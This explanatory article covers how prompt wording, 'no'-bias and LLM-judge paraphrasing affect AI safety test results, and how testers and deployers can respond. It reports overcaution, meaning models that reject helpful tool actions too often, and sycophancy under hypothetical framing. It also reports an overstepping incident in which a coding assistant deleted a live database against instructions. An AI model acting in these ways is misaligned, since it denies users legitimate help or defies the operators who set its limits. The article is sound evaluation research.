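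The experiment used seven base prompts and ran each variation four times. On the honesty and persuasion tests, a judge gave each reply a yes or no, so one different reply could move the rate for a reworded prompt by 25 percentage points. With so few runs, the results suggest that rewording can shift the results of a safety test, but they do not show which kinds of rewording matter or by how much. Presenting the request as hypothetical had the most consistent effect, making replies more sycophantic. That change in wording is arguably meaningful, since a person who asks "what if" may want a different kind of answer.

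If a tester uses a single wording and finds that a new model lies less often than its predecessor, the difference could come from that wording. Running both models on the same set of varied wordings, with repeats, would show whether the improvement holds in general.

### Questions that favour "no"

Safety testers often ask a model whether an action is right, and its answer can depend on which way round they put the question. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* with questions about tools. In one, someone uses a humidifier to bring a very dry room back to normal, and the model must say whether this is a wise choice. In another, the person uses an industrial dehumidifier, which would make the room even drier.

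The researchers separated two reasons for a wrong answer. A model may be unable to tell helpful actions from harmful ones, or it may be able to but act too rarely or too often. A single accuracy score doesn't show which problem a model has. On a separate test of when to use a tool, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same accuracy, 65% and 64%. But Gemma rarely used the tool, even when it should have, while Phi used it on most questions, often when it should not have.

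To measure reluctance, Dong and colleagues scored each action from −3 to +3 by how many steps closer to normal it brings the situation. A very dry room is two steps from normal, so a humidifier that adds two steps of moisture scores +2, and a dehumidifier that removes three steps scores −3. A model's threshold is the score at which it is equally likely to approve or reject the action. An unbiased model would have a threshold near zero. Of the 21 models whose threshold the researchers could determine, 18 had a positive one, so they approved too few actions.

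The researchers then reversed the question for 16 models, for example by asking "Is using the tool a mistake?" Now "no" approves the action. If t is a model's real reluctance and b its preference for the word "no", then

- threshold in the ordinary wording = t + b
- threshold in the reversed wording = t − b

and the average of the two thresholds is t. For four models (three versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and one of GLM-4), b was between 3 and 4 while t was within one step of zero. Take t = 0 and b = 3.5. In the ordinary wording the threshold is +3.5, so the model would usually reject even the most helpful tool. In the reversed wording it is −3.5, so the model would usually approve even the most harmful one. Thresholds outside the range from −3 to +3 are extrapolations, so the exact values mean little, but the direction is clear.

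A reversed question is not always the exact opposite of the original. For example, using a tool that makes no difference is neither wise nor a mistake, so "no" is a sensible answer to both versions. This could explain some of the preference for "no", but not a preference that extends to clearly helpful and clearly harmful tools.

For the other 12 models, t was still positive after the researchers had separated out the preference for "no", so testers cannot attribute all reluctance to wording. They can distinguish reluctance from a preference for "no" by asking each question both ways. A model that nearly always answers "no" will look cautious if a test asks only "Should the agent delete these files?" If it also answers "no" to "Would it be a mistake to delete these files?", the test has measured a preference for a word. Cheung and colleagues found a similar preference for "no" in chatbots'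 moral advice.

### When an AI system does the marking

Testers often use a second AI system as a judge, because people cannot read tens of thousands of replies. The judge has its own prompt, and rewording that prompt can change the verdict on the same reply.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five models instructions for judging text, each in an original wording and four paraphrases. The tasks ranged from checking whether an answer was correct to rating how interesting a conversation was. The researchers, at the freelancing company Upwork, measured agreement between the verdicts with a statistic called kappa:

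kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two wordings lead to the same verdict on 85% of replies and would do so on 75% by chance, kappa is (0.85 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75) = 0.40. Kappa can therefore be low even when the verdicts usually match.

Five runs of the AI judges with identical wording, at a temperature of almost zero, gave a kappa of 0.89. Ten people who judged 650 items under the same varied instructions reached 0.80. The AI judges' kappa across the five wordings was much lower than either, but the paper is inconsistent about the figure. Its text gives 0.24, while the averages in its main table come to 0.40.

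Agreement was higher when the task had a firmer standard. Averaged over the five models, kappa was 0.69 for judging whether an answer was supported by the evidence provided, and 0.28 for rating open-ended replies. GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.85 on checking correct answers, almost as high as the rerun figure.

Some of the paraphrases probably called for slightly different judgements. In one version, judges had to decide whether a reply was "understandable", and in another, whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". The second test is stricter, so a judge could reasonably answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. Human reviewers gave pairs of prompts an average score of 76 out of 100 for how far they required the same task, which is high but leaves room for real differences. But the people in the comparison worked from the same paraphrases and still agreed much more.

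A judge's verdicts can also vary when the wording stays the same. When Subasic and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.7, a common setting, identical prompts gave a kappa of 0.39, about the same as the table's average for rewording. The result of a single run at such a setting can therefore depend on both the prompt's wording and random sampling.

In some cases a different wording changed which of two models the judge ranked higher. Subasic and colleagues reduced this instability by combining verdicts from several wordings. Doing this for every reply takes five times as much computing as a single judgement, while a selective version takes about twice as much and keeps 86% of the robustness. Neither version helps when the judge makes the same mistake with every wording.

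These results also matter for the Princeton study, because its safety scores come from GPT-4o, which read each agent's record and decided whether the agent had broken a rule. Rabanser and colleagues list this use of GPT-4o as a limitation. A small difference between two agents' safety scores could depend on how the researchers worded GPT-4o's instructions.

### What testers and deployers can do

How much testing is worthwhile depends on what happens to the output. A programmer who reviews every suggestion will catch many of a coding assistant's mistakes, whereas nobody checks a refund before an automated system pays it. Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter requirements for systems that act on their own, such as a minimum consistency score that an agent must reach before it leaves a trial.

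A company could collect wordings from real users by drawing several hundred messages at random from its records, grouping those with the same request, and having people confirm that each group has one right answer. This captures customers' typos, dialects and half-finished sentences. It takes staff time and raises privacy questions, since real messages contain names and account details. The sample leaves out people who gave up on the service or have not started using it, as well as anyone who deliberately searches for a wording that works in their favour. Small groups of users need extra sampling, because a group that sends 1% of the messages will contribute only about three to a sample of 300.

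A tester who runs each wording only once cannot tell a bad wording from bad luck. But testing 200 tasks in ten wordings with three runs each takes 6,000 runs, compared with 200 for running each task once in a single wording. When runs are limited, adding wordings improves the estimate of the average more than adding reruns does. Suppose a system is right about 86% of the time on a task, and half of the variance in its marks comes from wording and half from chance. Sixty wordings run once each give a standard error of 4.5 percentage points, while ten wordings run six times each give 8.4. A tester could run most wordings once and repeat only a subset to measure how much results vary by chance. A tester also can't use reruns from one day to predict how the system will behave after the supplier updates the model. Dong and colleagues found thresholds of +2.18 and −1.10 for two releases of the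 same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

A useful report gives the average accuracy, the accuracy for each kind of wording, the number of wordings, and the share of tasks the system got right in all of them (all-wordings accuracy). It should also give the share of tasks the system got right in every rerun, using as many reruns as wordings. If a system solves 85% of tasks in all of ten reruns and 70% in all of ten wordings, changing the wording lowers the score by about 15 points more than rerunning alone does. Reporting these figures takes almost no extra work once the runs exist, but the result will look worse than a competitor's single score. Serious failures need a separate count because all-wordings accuracy doesn't distinguish a harmless slip from a dangerous mistake.

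Developers who see the test wordings will fix the system's behaviour on those wordings, perhaps without improving it on others. Brittlebench and similar public tests carry this risk as soon as they are published. A company could set aside a third of its collected wordings and use them only for the final check before release. This leaves developers with fewer examples to learn from. Each failed check also reveals something about the reserved wordings, which gradually makes them less useful, so the company has to replace them with new messages from users. Even a fresh reserve contains only the kinds of wording that users have already sent.

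Critical limits are better enforced outside the prompt. If an agent must never refund more than $500 without approval, the payment system can reject any larger refund that lacks a supervisor's authorisation. The wording of a customer's message cannot change that, because the check does not involve the model. Rabanser and colleagues mention that an AI assistant from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Giving the assistant an account without permission to delete the database would have prevented this.

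Such limits take engineering work and sometimes block a legitimate request, such as a $600 refund when no supervisor is available. They also cover only what a program can check. The payment system would still let the agent pay a hundred wrong refunds of $400 unless it had a daily limit, and no permission setting can stop a model from giving a customer bad advice.
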